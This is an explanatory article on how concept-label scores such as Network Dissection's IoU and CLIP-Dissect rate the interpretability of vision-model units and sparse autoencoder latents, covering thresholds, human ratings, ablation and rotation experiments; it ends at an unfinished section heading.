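# Concept-label scores for vision units, from Network Dissection to CLIP-Dissect, and how they compare CLIP neurons with sparse autoencoder latents

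## What is being scored: units, concepts and labels

A concept-label score measures how well one small part of a vision model matches a named concept, such as "dog", "lamp" or "striped". A vision model is a neural network that turns an image into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and its training does not attach a meaning to any single number. To find out what a number stands for, researchers run the model on many images, record where the number is high, and look for a word that fits. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes an automated form of this search, which compares the image regions where the number is high with regions that people have outlined and named. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) matches the numbers to text without outlined regions, using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.

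Researchers have since applied the same tools to CLIP itself and to sparse autoencoders, small networks that convert CLIP's numbers into another, usually longer, list in which most entries are zero. They have also developed scores that use no words and measure only how similar to each other the images that make a number high are. Researchers use both kinds of score to judge whether the entries in the sparse list are easier to interpret than CLIP's own numbers, and the two kinds sometimes lead to different conclusions.

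### Units

A unit is any single scalar output inside a model. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word this broadly, to include neurons, channels, directions in activation space and sparse autoencoder latents. An attention head is not a unit because it outputs a vector. One formula can then score every kind of unit, but the kinds behave differently in ways that affect the scores.

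Network Dissection was built for convolutional networks, where the unit is a channel. A channel applies one learned filter at every position of the image, producing a grid of numbers called the activation map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 256 channels. Network Dissection needs the map because it compares locations. CLIP-Dissect averages the map into one number per image, which discards the locations. Oikarinen and Weng follow earlier work in calling a channel a "neuron".

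A vision transformer, the architecture of the CLIP models most relevant here, divides an image into patches and represents each patch by a vector, called a token. An extra token, CLS (for "classification"), summarizes the whole image. Each layer adds its output to these vectors, and the running sum is called the residual stream. The unit is one coordinate of a token's vector. A raw CLIP neuron is one coordinate of a CLIP layer's activation vector, before a sparse autoencoder is applied. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) uses the coordinates of the CLS token as the baseline for evaluating sparse autoencoders.

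Raw CLIP neurons are dense, meaning that their activations are almost never exactly zero. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) lists 100% of features as active in ordinary CLIP models, compared with 2.8% in a published sparse autoencoder for one of those models. Raw CLIP neurons can also take negative values. Many convolutional networks apply a ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, but the residual stream has no such cut-off. A score that looks only at the images with the highest activations therefore misses whatever a neuron encodes in its negative values. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a framework for language models, lists this among the common limitations of activation-based evaluation.

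There is another reason to be cautious about this baseline. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates that the architecture singles out, for instance by applying an activation function to each one separately. Convolutional channels meet that condition, but coordinates of the residual stream do not. If all the stream's vectors were transformed and the weights that read from it reversed the transformation, the model would be identical but its coordinates would be entirely different. On this account, there is no reason to expect a residual stream coordinate to represent anything in particular. A low score for raw CLIP neurons is therefore weaker evidence against CLIP's representation as a whole than a low score for channels would be against a convolutional network's.

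### CLIP as the instrument and as the object

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors of the same length. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and compares every image with every text. Training raises the cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one) for the N real pairs and lowers it for the N² − N wrong ones. The loss multiplies the similarities by a learned scale factor and averages two cross-entropy terms, one for picking the right text for each image and one for picking the right image for each text. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step included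 more than a billion wrong combinations.

After training, CLIP can compare an image with any phrase by comparing their vectors. CLIP-Dissect uses this to estimate how well each image fits each word, while the units being labeled belong to some other network. Pach and colleagues measure CLIP itself and use a separate image encoder, DINOv2, to compute the similarities between images. If CLIP is used both to measure and as the network being measured, a confusion between two concepts inside CLIP could affect both the unit and the measurement, and the score might not reveal it.

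### Polysemantic units and sparse autoencoders

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts and monosemantic if it responds to one. Pach and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires for both cellphones and rulers. No single ordinary word describes such a neuron, and the label "cellphone" would be wrong for its images of rulers.

One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. When features use these directions, one active feature looks like a slight activation of others. This does little harm if features are sparse, i.e. rarely present, because they seldom interfere. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a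 toy network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon, so the features had to share the two coordinates.

Superposition and polysemanticity are related but distinct, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out, and superposition may explain only some polysemantic neurons. Features can also lie at an angle to the coordinates in a residual stream even when there are no more features than coordinates.

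Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to recover the separate features in either case. An SAE takes the activation vector *v* of one layer, with *d* coordinates, and computes from it a code φ(*v*) with ω entries. Each entry is a latent. A decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the code. In the notation of Pach and colleagues:

$$\phi(v)=\sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\top}(v-b)\big),\qquad \hat v=W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top}\,\phi(v)+b$$

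$$\mathcal{L}(v)=\lVert v-\hat v\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\lVert\phi(v)\rVert_1$$

Here W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, *b* is a learned offset, and σ is, in the simplest version, the ReLU function. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' activations, weighted by the constant λ, and minimising it drives most of them to zero. Each latent has its own direction in the original space, and the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the few directions whose latents are active. The ratio ω/*d* is the expansion factor, which Pach and colleagues varied from 1 to 64. The loss does not use concepts or labels, so whether a latent matches a concept has to be tested.

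Later variants change how the sparsity comes about:

- TopK, from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest latents for each input.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the *n* × *k* largest activations across a batch of *n* inputs, so that some inputs can use more latents than others, and switches to a fixed threshold after training.
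- Matryoshka SAEs, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train nested sets of latents, each of which must reconstruct the input alone, so that the early latents tend to capture general concepts and the later ones more specific concepts.

A latent differs from a raw CLIP neuron most visibly in its firing rate, the share of images (or image locations) on which a unit's activation is above zero. An SAE's average firing rate is the number of latents active per image divided by the total number of latents. Pach and colleagues set the number active per image to 20. The output vector of CLIP's ViT-L/14 model has 768 coordinates, so an expansion factor of 1 gives 768 latents and an average firing rate of about 2.6%. An expansion factor of 64 gives 49,152 latents and an average of 0.04%, or about four images in ten thousand.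 A raw CLIP neuron, which takes both positive and negative values, can easily be above zero on thousands of those ten thousand images.

Some latents never fire. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents in language-model SAEs were "dead" in this way when they took no steps to prevent it. Qin and colleagues ran a published CLIP SAE on the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and only 45.1% of its latents had the two activating images that their score required. They left the rest out of the average, which is defensible because a latent with too few images can't be scored, but the average then describes less than half of that SAE.

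### Probing sets and concept sets

Scoring a unit requires a probing set, the images on which its activations are recorded. A concept-label score also requires a concept set, the list of labels or words from which the unit's description comes.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng show that nearly all existing methods for evaluating a label share one structure. Each unit *k* has an activation vector *a*ₖ, with an entry for every image (or pixel) in the probing set. Each concept *t* has a concept vector *c*ₜ, whose entries record whether, or how probably, the concept is present in that image or pixel. The score is a function *s*(*a*ₖ, *c*ₜ). Methods differ in the function, the images, whether they work on pixels or whole images, and the source of *c*ₜ, which can be human annotators, another model, or pictures generated from the concept's name.

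Network Dissection takes both its probing set and its concept set from Broden, an image dataset with 1,197 labels that range from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that matches an understandable concept will score badly if Broden has no label for it. CLIP-Dissect separates the two sets, so any images can be used with any list of words. The default list is the 20,000 most common English words. This vocabulary is far larger than Broden's, but the method relies on CLIP's estimate of what an image shows instead of an annotator's.

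Both methods score every concept in the set and keep the one with the highest score. Some concept always scores highest, even for a unit that responds to nothing in particular, so having a label is no evidence that the label is good. Network Dissection therefore requires a minimum score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng add that a label should be evaluated on different images from those used to choose it, because it may fit only those first images.

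### Selectivity, label accuracy and coherence

Claims that a unit is "interpretable" can rest on three different properties. Selectivity is how much the unit responds to one concept and not to others. Label accuracy is how well a given label describes what the unit responds to. Coherence is how similar the images that activate the unit are to one another.

A small example from Oikarinen, Yan and Weng shows how the first two differ. Six pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active only on the dogs and the cat, so it is perfectly selective for pets. The label "dog" misses the cat, while "animal" covers all three pictures on which the unit is active but also the three on which it is inactive. IoU, the score used in Network Dissection, divides the overlap of two sets by their union. It is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat". If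 "pet" is removed from the concept set, the best available label becomes "dog" and the score drops by a third, even though the unit is unchanged.

A label can also be accurate for a neuron that is not selective. In the framework of Puri and colleagues, a feature may encode entirely unrelated topics, provided that its description names them all, so "cellphones and rulers" would be an accurate label for the neuron that fires for both. IoU and SoftWPMI (the function CLIP-Dissect uses to match activations to words) therefore primarily measure label accuracy.

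Coherence can be scored without a label. The MonoSemanticity score of Pach and colleagues averages the similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs that activate the unit strongly. Clarity, an older related measure, appears in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025). Later papers compute it over different sets of images. *DUNE* (2026), a paper on disentangling polysemantic neurons, uses a unit's 30 most activating images, while Qin and colleagues use every image whose activation is above a small threshold. Puri and colleagues use the name Clarity for a different measure, which assesses label accuracy by testing whether examples written from a description activate the feature.

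Pach and colleagues define monosemanticity as the similarity between the inputs that activate a neuron, so their score treats coherence as selectivity. Their human raters also judged coherence, choosing which of two sets of images looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". This is often harmless, because a unit that fires on both cellphones and rulers will have images that look different. But coherence and selectivity can differ. A unit that responds to stripes is selective, but it fires on zebras, shirts and pedestrian crossings, which an encoder that groups images by object will represent as dissimilar. A unit that fires on only half of all parrot photographs has very coherent images, but it is a poor parrot detector because it misses the other half.

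Measuring selectivity directly requires counting two kinds of error over the whole probing set: images that contain the concept but don't activate the unit, and images that lack the concept but do activate it. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained*, applied several selectivity measures to the same AlexNet units and got divergent estimates. Even the units that ranked as most selective missed many images of their category, fired on many images outside it, or both. A concept-label score is evidence of selectivity only to the extent that it penalises both errors, and only for concepts in the concept set.

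## Overlap with labelled image regions: Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scores a channel for a concept by how closely the image regions the channel highlights match the regions labelled with that concept. A channel's score for "lamp" falls if it highlights things that are not lamps or leaves lamps unhighlighted. The method needs no further training because it only runs images through a trained network and records activations. The longer journal version, by Zhou and colleagues, keeps the formula and adds more networks and a fuller account of the human ratings.

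### The Broden dataset

Bau and colleagues built Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, by merging five existing collections and adding colour labels.

| Type of concept | Average images per class | Number of classes | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 59,250 | 11 | A program |
| Textures | 140 | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Materials | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
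| Parts of objects | 854 | 234 | Pascal-Part and ADE |
| Objects | 491 | 584 | Pascal-Context and ADE |
| Scenes | 38 | 468 | ADE |

The classes in the table add up to 1,376, although both papers give the total as 1,197. Neither paper explains the difference. One possible explanation is that some words appear under more than one category.

Objects, parts and materials are labelled pixel by pixel, while scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A program gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms so that each class matches one English word, dropped positional words such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least ten images. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel that the original annotators marked "left front cat leg" counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

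### From activation map to score

For an image *x*, channel *k* produces an activation map *A*ₖ(*x*), which has a much lower resolution than the image. In the last convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG-16, the map is a 14 × 14 grid of numbers for an image of 224 × 224 pixels.

The first step is to choose a threshold *T*ₖ for each channel, such that the channel's activation exceeds it at 0.5% of all positions in all Broden images:

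$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Channels differ in their typical range of values, so each gets its own threshold. The method ignores all activations below it, even moderately strong ones. (A sparse autoencoder latent may be above zero at fewer than 0.5% of positions, in which case no positive threshold satisfies the equation.)

Next, the coarse map has to match the resolution of the annotations. Bau and colleagues enlarge it by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between grid points with weighted averages of their neighbours, and they place each grid value at the centre of the image region on which it depends. Every pixel where the enlarged map reaches *T*ₖ goes into a binary mask *M*ₖ(*x*). If *L*_c(*x*) is the set of pixels labelled with concept *c*, the score is

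$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums come before the division, so the score is one ratio for the whole dataset rather than an average of scores for single images. A photograph where a lamp fills half the frame therefore affects the score more than one with a small lamp in the corner.

For each concept, Bau and colleagues also restrict the sums to images with at least one label from the concept's category. The score for "lamp" uses every image with an object label, including those without lamps. It leaves out pictures from the texture collection, for example, because they have no object outlines. If one of them showed a lamp and were counted, the score would wrongly penalize a channel for highlighting it.

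A channel counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, its label is the one with the highest IoU. To summarise a layer, Bau and colleagues count the different concepts that its channels detect, which they call the number of unique detectors. For example, a layer with ten lamp channels and one dog channel has eleven detectors but two unique detectors.

### A worked example and a ceiling

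Suppose the counted images contain one million pixels. A channel's mask covers 0.5% of them, or 5,000 pixels, and lamps cover 2%, or 20,000. If 3,000 of the mask's pixels lie on lamps, the union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 3,000 = 22,000 pixels, and the IoU is 3,000 / 22,000, or about 0.14. This is well above the cut-off, although the mask covers only 15% of the lamp area.

Even if all 5,000 highlighted pixels lay on lamps, the IoU would be only 5,000 / 20,000 = 0.25. The mask is too small to cover the lamps, so no channel can do better. In general, let the mask cover a share *q* of the counted pixels, the concept a share *p*, and their overlap a share *i*. Then

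$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{i}{p+q-i}$$

IoU grows with *i*, which cannot exceed the smaller of the two areas. If the concept is larger than the mask, the maximum IoU is *q*/*p*, reached when *i* = *q*. With *q* = 0.005, this maximum falls to the 0.04 threshold when *p* is 12.5%, so no channel can count as a detector for a concept that covers more than an eighth of the counted pixels. If the concept is smaller than the mask, the maximum is *p*/*q*, which drops below 0.04 when the concept covers less than 0.02% of the pixels.

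The same formula gives the overlap that a channel needs in order to reach the cut-off, which varies a great deal with the size of the concept:

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the mask that must lie on the concept for IoU = 0.04 | Multiple of chance overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% | 15 |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% | 10 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% | 8 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% | 8 |
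| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% | 8 |

A channel can thus pass as a lamp detector while four fifths of its highlighted area lies on other things. For a concept that covers a tenth of the pixels, about four fifths of the channel's highlighted area must lie on the concept for it to pass. Bau and colleagues describe IoU as comparable across networks. The formula supports that for a given concept, but it does not make scores comparable across concepts.

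These figures assume that the mask covers 0.5% of the counted pixels. However, Bau and colleagues set the threshold on all of Broden and count only part of it for most categories. The averages in their table imply that texture images make up at most about 11% of the dataset. If all of a channel's strongest activations fall in those images, its mask covers about 4.5% of them, and the 12.5% limit disappears. If a channel responds mostly to other kinds of image, its mask covers less than 0.5% of the texture images, and the limit is lower. Interpolation can also change the coverage slightly, because the threshold comes from the coarse map.

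This does not apply to colours, because every pixel has a colour name, so every image counts and the mask's share stays near 0.5%. Eleven colours cover all the pixels, an average of 9% each, and a colour with that share can have an IoU of at most about 0.055. Any colour that covers more than an eighth of Broden cannot reach the detection threshold.

Zhou and colleagues varied the threshold for AlexNet's last convolutional layer, conv5, so that the highlighted share ranged from 0.25% to 4%. With a larger share, more channels received general labels such as colours and textures. One of their example channels responds to paintings and another to horses, but at loose thresholds the best label for both was "brown". The ceiling partly explains this shift, because raising *q* to 4% raises the limit on *p* from 12.5% to 100%, which lets large concepts compete. Zhou and colleagues chose 0.5% because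 it brings out specific concepts. A channel's label therefore depends on the threshold, and the 0.5% setting favours small, specific concepts regardless of the network.

### Human ratings of the labels

Bau and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the labels. The workers saw 15 images with a channel's most active regions highlighted and decided whether a given phrase described most of those regions. The channels came from an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of photographs in 205 scene categories.

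The phrases came from people and from Network Dissection. In an earlier study, three people had independently written a short description of each channel. If the three agreed, Bau and colleagues used the shared description. If not, they used the one whose writer was most confident. They counted a channel as interpretable if a new group of raters accepted its human description. For these channels, other raters judged the human descriptions and the Network Dissection labels in random order, without knowing which was which.

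| Layer | Interpretable channels | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Bau and colleagues call the conv5 labels comparable to human descriptions, which is generous given the gap of 20 percentage points. Part of that gap arises because the comparison included only channels whose human descriptions raters had already accepted, which favoured the human descriptions. On the other hand, the percentages leave out the 62 conv5 channels that people could not describe. Network Dissection's accepted labels cover about 138 channels, or 54% of the whole layer.

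The results also differ by type of concept. In conv5, raters accepted 75% of the method's labels for object channels. For texture channels, they accepted only 39% of the method's labels, compared with 96% of the human descriptions. In some disagreements, the method and people described the same pattern differently. For one conv4 channel, the method chose "crosswalk" and people wrote "horizontal lines"; for another, it chose "chequered" and people wrote "windows". Bau and colleagues blame the vocabulary for the results at conv1, because Broden's colours and textures match only a minority of the simple patterns that channels there respond to.

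This evaluation covers only the strongest activations. A channel's top fifteen images can confirm that its highest responses are to lamps, but they don't show which lamps it misses.

### Comparing networks

Bau and colleagues designed the count of unique detectors to compare networks. In the last convolutional layer, where most object detectors appear, they found the most unique detectors in ResNet, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues later placed DenseNet second. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained to recognise ImageNet objects. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* (Zhou, Bau and Torralba, 2017) gives the counts for object concepts. The percentages below are those counts divided by the number of channels, 256 for AlexNet and 2,048 for ResNet.

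| Network and training data | Object detectors | Unique objects | Channels that detect an object | Unique objects per 100 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 49 | 21 | 19% | 8.2 |
| AlexNet, Places | 81 | 40 | 32% | 15.6 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 858 | 75 | 42% | 3.7 |
| ResNet, Places | 774 | 84 | 38% | 4.1 |

ResNet has more detectors than AlexNet by every absolute count, but it also has eight times as many channels, and many of them share a label. Relative to its size, AlexNet covers more objects. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the raw count favours large networks, and report that VGG comes first when they divide unique detectors by channels. They still prefer the raw count as a measure of how many concepts a network covers, and their experiment on width gives this choice some support. Tripling AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 channels produced many more unique detectors,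 but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few, so extra channels alone do not seem to account for ResNet's lead.

Bau and colleagues argue that scene training has an advantage because a scene contains several objects, so detecting them helps to classify it. The test images may also contribute. Broden's scenes and many of its objects and parts come from ADE, whose scene photographs resemble the training images of a Places network more than those of an ImageNet network.

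The training task also affects which kinds of detector appear. Bau and colleagues tested versions of AlexNet that learned without human labels, through tasks such as colouring black-and-white photographs, reassembling shuffled image pieces or predicting the sound that accompanies a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and none came close to the networks trained on ImageNet or Places. The colouring network, whose input has no colour, had almost no colour detectors. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network to write captions, many object detectors appeared.

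The number of detectors doesn't track accuracy closely. Adding batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy on Places205 from 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalization lets the network rotate its internal axes more freely, which relates to their experiment on deliberately rotated layers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found a similar effect when they switched off a random half of the conv5 channels at each training step. The network had to spread its information over more channels, and far fewer channels matched a concept.

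### Is 0.04 too low?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, doubts that such matches show much. He points out that the cut-off of 0.04 is very low and that Bau and colleagues do not justify it. He also notes that even their best examples reach only about 0.30, which he reads as a 30% match. Only a small fraction of ResNet's channels pass the cut-off for any concept, he adds, and up to 37 channels share the label "airplane".

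On the first point, Bau and colleagues report that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but not the order of the networks, though they do not print the alternative counts. Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues (2021) make the same defence for chest X-ray networks in *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*, arguing that the cut-off affects the number of detectors but the comparison between models is what matters. One of their comparisons shows why the count is useful. A network trained with extra weight on rare diseases had 100 detectors, against 65 without the weighting, although its classification accuracy was no better.

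This defence applies to rankings of networks, but not to the claim that a particular channel is a lamp detector, because that claim depends on the absolute score. It also does not apply to comparisons between papers that calculate the score differently. For example, Khakzar and colleagues use the same 0.04 threshold but sum only over images that contain the concept. Highlighting images without the concept therefore does not lower a channel's score, which is always at least as high as under the original formula.

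Freiesleben's figure of 30% needs correcting because IoU is stricter than a percentage of agreement. Two areas of equal size that share half their area have an IoU of 0.33. The *Network Dissection* project page of Bau, Zhou and colleagues lists example channels with scores up to 0.293 in ResNet and 0.205 in VGG. At the nominal mask size, the maximum score for a concept that covers 2% of the counted pixels is 0.25, so scores in this range can be close to the best possible.

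The cut-off itself is harder to defend for single channels. It is always at least eight times the overlap expected by chance, which rules out coincidence for any one pair of channel and concept. But the method picks the best of more than a thousand concepts, and concepts occur together in photographs, so a channel can pass the cut-off for "bed" because it responds to something that is usually near a bed. Freiesleben's claim about the fraction of channels conflicts with the counts printed by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in which 38% to 42% of ResNet's channels detect an object, even before parts, textures and other categories are counted. He is right that many channels share a label, since 774 channels in the Places version cover 84 objects, an average of about nine each.

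### The vocabulary, and a segmentation model in place of annotators

Zhou and colleagues mention "the corner of a room" as a concept missing from Broden, so a channel that detects room corners would score badly. A channel's concept can also be too specific. For example, a channel for the legs of wooden stools would highlight only a small part of each chair and score poorly on "chair". A low score can therefore mean that the channel is uninterpretable or that the concept list is incomplete, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

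Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed the need for hand-labelled test images. They produced the concept masks with a segmentation model, which can label the pixels of any image. It recognises 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours, though many of the parts are just the top, bottom, left or right half of an object. This let them score channels on any photographs, and on images generated by another network, which have no annotations.

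They also raised the highlighted share from 0.5% to 1%, which raises the limit on concept size from 12.5% to 25%. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, trained on 365 kinds of scene, they found channels for 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 of the 11 colours. The 2017 results for AlexNet's conv5 included only one colour. The networks and labels also differ, so the threshold is only one possible reason for the increase in colours.

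The substitute annotator, a network built and trained for segmentation, makes many mistakes. Its mean IoU is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials, so even a channel that found every object perfectly would disagree with some of its masks. The object average is only about 0.23, so an IoU of 0.2 or 0.3 looks respectable for a single channel trained without object outlines. The network's and the channel's scores are not strictly comparable, because the network's masks can be any size.

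The same paper also shows that a channel with a low IoU can still be good at detecting whether a concept is present. Channel 150 of VGG-16 has an IoU of only 0.09 with "airplane". Bau, Zhu and colleagues applied a single threshold to its highest activation in each image to separate the two airplane classes in ImageNet from the other classes. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to airplanes and non-airplanes, was 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. IoU penalises the channel for highlighting only part of the airplane, which matters little for detecting whether an airplane is present.

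### Does the channel play the concept's role?

Freiesleben's most important objection is that Network Dissection tests only whether a part of a model is active when a concept is present. In his account, the part represents the concept only if removing or changing it also removes or changes what the concept contributes to the prediction. The objection would stand even if every IoU were high, because a channel could be active on every airplane without affecting the prediction.

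Testing the second condition requires ablation, which means forcing a channel's output to zero and measuring how much the network's performance drops. Morcos and colleagues reported in 2018 that units with high class selectivity contribute little to a network's overall accuracy. In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) likewise concluded that interpretable units are not critical to generalization.

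Zhou, Sun and colleagues confirmed the finding about overall accuracy but argued that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They removed one channel at a time from AlexNet and recorded the change in accuracy for each class. Removing a channel that responds to beds lowered accuracy over 365 kinds of scene only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom". Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points, with no comparable drop overall. For more than half of the conv5 channels, removal lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class. With 365 classes, the largest loss will be sizeable partly by chance, but removing random directions in the same layer, which is subject to the same chance effect, did less damage.

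They also tested whether concept scores predict which scene class suffers most when a channel is removed. A simple classifier predicted this class from the channel's IoU with every Broden concept. It was right for 38.7% of the channels in two networks that it had not seen during training. This is far better than random guessing among 365 classes, so the labels carry some information about function.

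Freiesleben was not convinced by this study. He puts the average loss in class accuracy at about 8% and infers that removing all 37 airplane channels from ResNet would probably do only minor harm. This inference is doubtful because losses accumulate as more channels are removed. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed the most damaging channels for a class one after another, accuracy on that class fell by an average of 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten, while removing random channels made almost no difference.

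Bau, Zhu and colleagues ran the largest version of this experiment on the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. For each class, they ranked the channels by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on the training images, then measured the effect of removing groups of channels on separate validation images. The network had to tell each class from all the others, and chance accuracy was 50%. The four most important channels for "ski resort" were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree.

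| Channels removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held for the other classes. Removing the 20 most important channels lowered accuracy on a class to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6% on average. Channels important to many classes also tended to have higher IoU than channels important to one class or none. This is some evidence that the scores are related to the channels' role in classification, and it is consistent with the network recognising scenes partly by the objects in them.

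It still falls short of Freiesleben's second condition. Bau, Zhu and colleagues chose the channels for their effect on a class and read the labels afterwards, so they did not test the effect of removing every channel labelled "snow". A scene classifier also has no output for snow, so one can measure whether it still recognises ski resorts, but only infer from this that it can no longer detect snow.

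An image generator avoids both difficulties, because the concept is visible in its output. In the same paper, Bau, Zhu and colleagues examined a generative adversarial network, a model that turns random numbers into realistic pictures, trained on photographs of churches. They ranked the channels in one layer by their IoU with "tree" and removed the top 20. Across 10,000 generated images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed the same, and the generator filled in the walls that the trees had hidden. Forcing 20 "door" channels to high values added doors to buildings, particularly where there was already a window, but almost never to trees or sky.

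Here, intervening on channels selected by their score for a concept changed that concept, which is close to what Freiesleben asks for. He regards this line of work on generators as a strong step in the right direction. But it took 20 channels to remove about half of the trees, so the function belongs to a group of channels, and the remaining trees come from outside that group. Similarly, one channel predicts large windows in generated kitchens with 78.2% accuracy but is inactive in some kitchens that have them.

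## One unit, one concept? Rotated bases and combined labels

Network Dissection scores one channel at a time and gives it at most one label. This assumes that individual channels are the right place to look for concepts, and that one word is enough to describe a channel. Either assumption could be false, since a concept might correspond to a combination of channels, and a channel might respond to several concepts. Researchers have tested the first assumption by scoring directions other than individual channels, and the second by allowing labels that combine several words.

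### Rotating the channels

At each position in an image, a layer with 256 channels produces a vector of 256 numbers. Each channel is one axis of a 256-dimensional space. Any other direction in that space also gives a number, a weighted sum of the channels, and Network Dissection can score this number in the same way. Bau and colleagues used this to compare two hypotheses:

1. Interpretable concepts appear in most directions. A random mixture of channels would then match a concept about as often as a single channel does, and there would be no reason to study channels in particular.
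2. Interpretable directions are unusual, and training tends to align them with individual channels.

Network Dissection treated the first hypothesis as the default because Szegedy and colleagues had found no difference between single units and random combinations of units.

Bau and colleagues tested this on conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places205. They drew a rotation *Q* of the 256-dimensional space uniformly at random, which preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. If *f*(*x*) is the layer's output for image *x*, they scored the 256 coordinates of *Qf*(*x*) as if they were channels. Under the first hypothesis, rotation would change which concepts were detected but leave their number about the same. Instead, the rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original.

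They also applied partial rotations *Q*^α, where α = 0 leaves the layer unchanged, α = 1 applies the full rotation, and values in between rotate it part of the way along the shortest path. The number of unique detectors fell as the rotation grew.

The rotation destroys no information. If *g* is the rest of the network, its prediction is *g*(*f*(*x*)). Define a new network *g*′ that first reverses the rotation with the transposed matrix *Q*ᵀ:

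$$g'(r)=g(Q^{\top}r),\qquad g'(Qf(x))=g(Q^{\top}Qf(x))=g(f(x))$$

The predictions are identical for every image, so discriminative power cannot change. Two layers can therefore be equally useful for classification even when one has five times as many unique detectors as the other. Bau and colleagues conclude that discriminative power neither guarantees interpretability nor requires it.

The result supports the second hypothesis only in comparison with random directions, which are a weak baseline. The squared weights of a random direction add up to one, so with 256 channels a typical weight is about 1/16 in size, positive or negative. A channel that responds to dogs therefore contributes only about a sixteenth of its activation, mixed with contributions from 255 other channels. Bau and colleagues did not test learned directions, such as those of a sparse autoencoder, so these could still match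 concepts better than the channels do.

### Why the channel axes might be special

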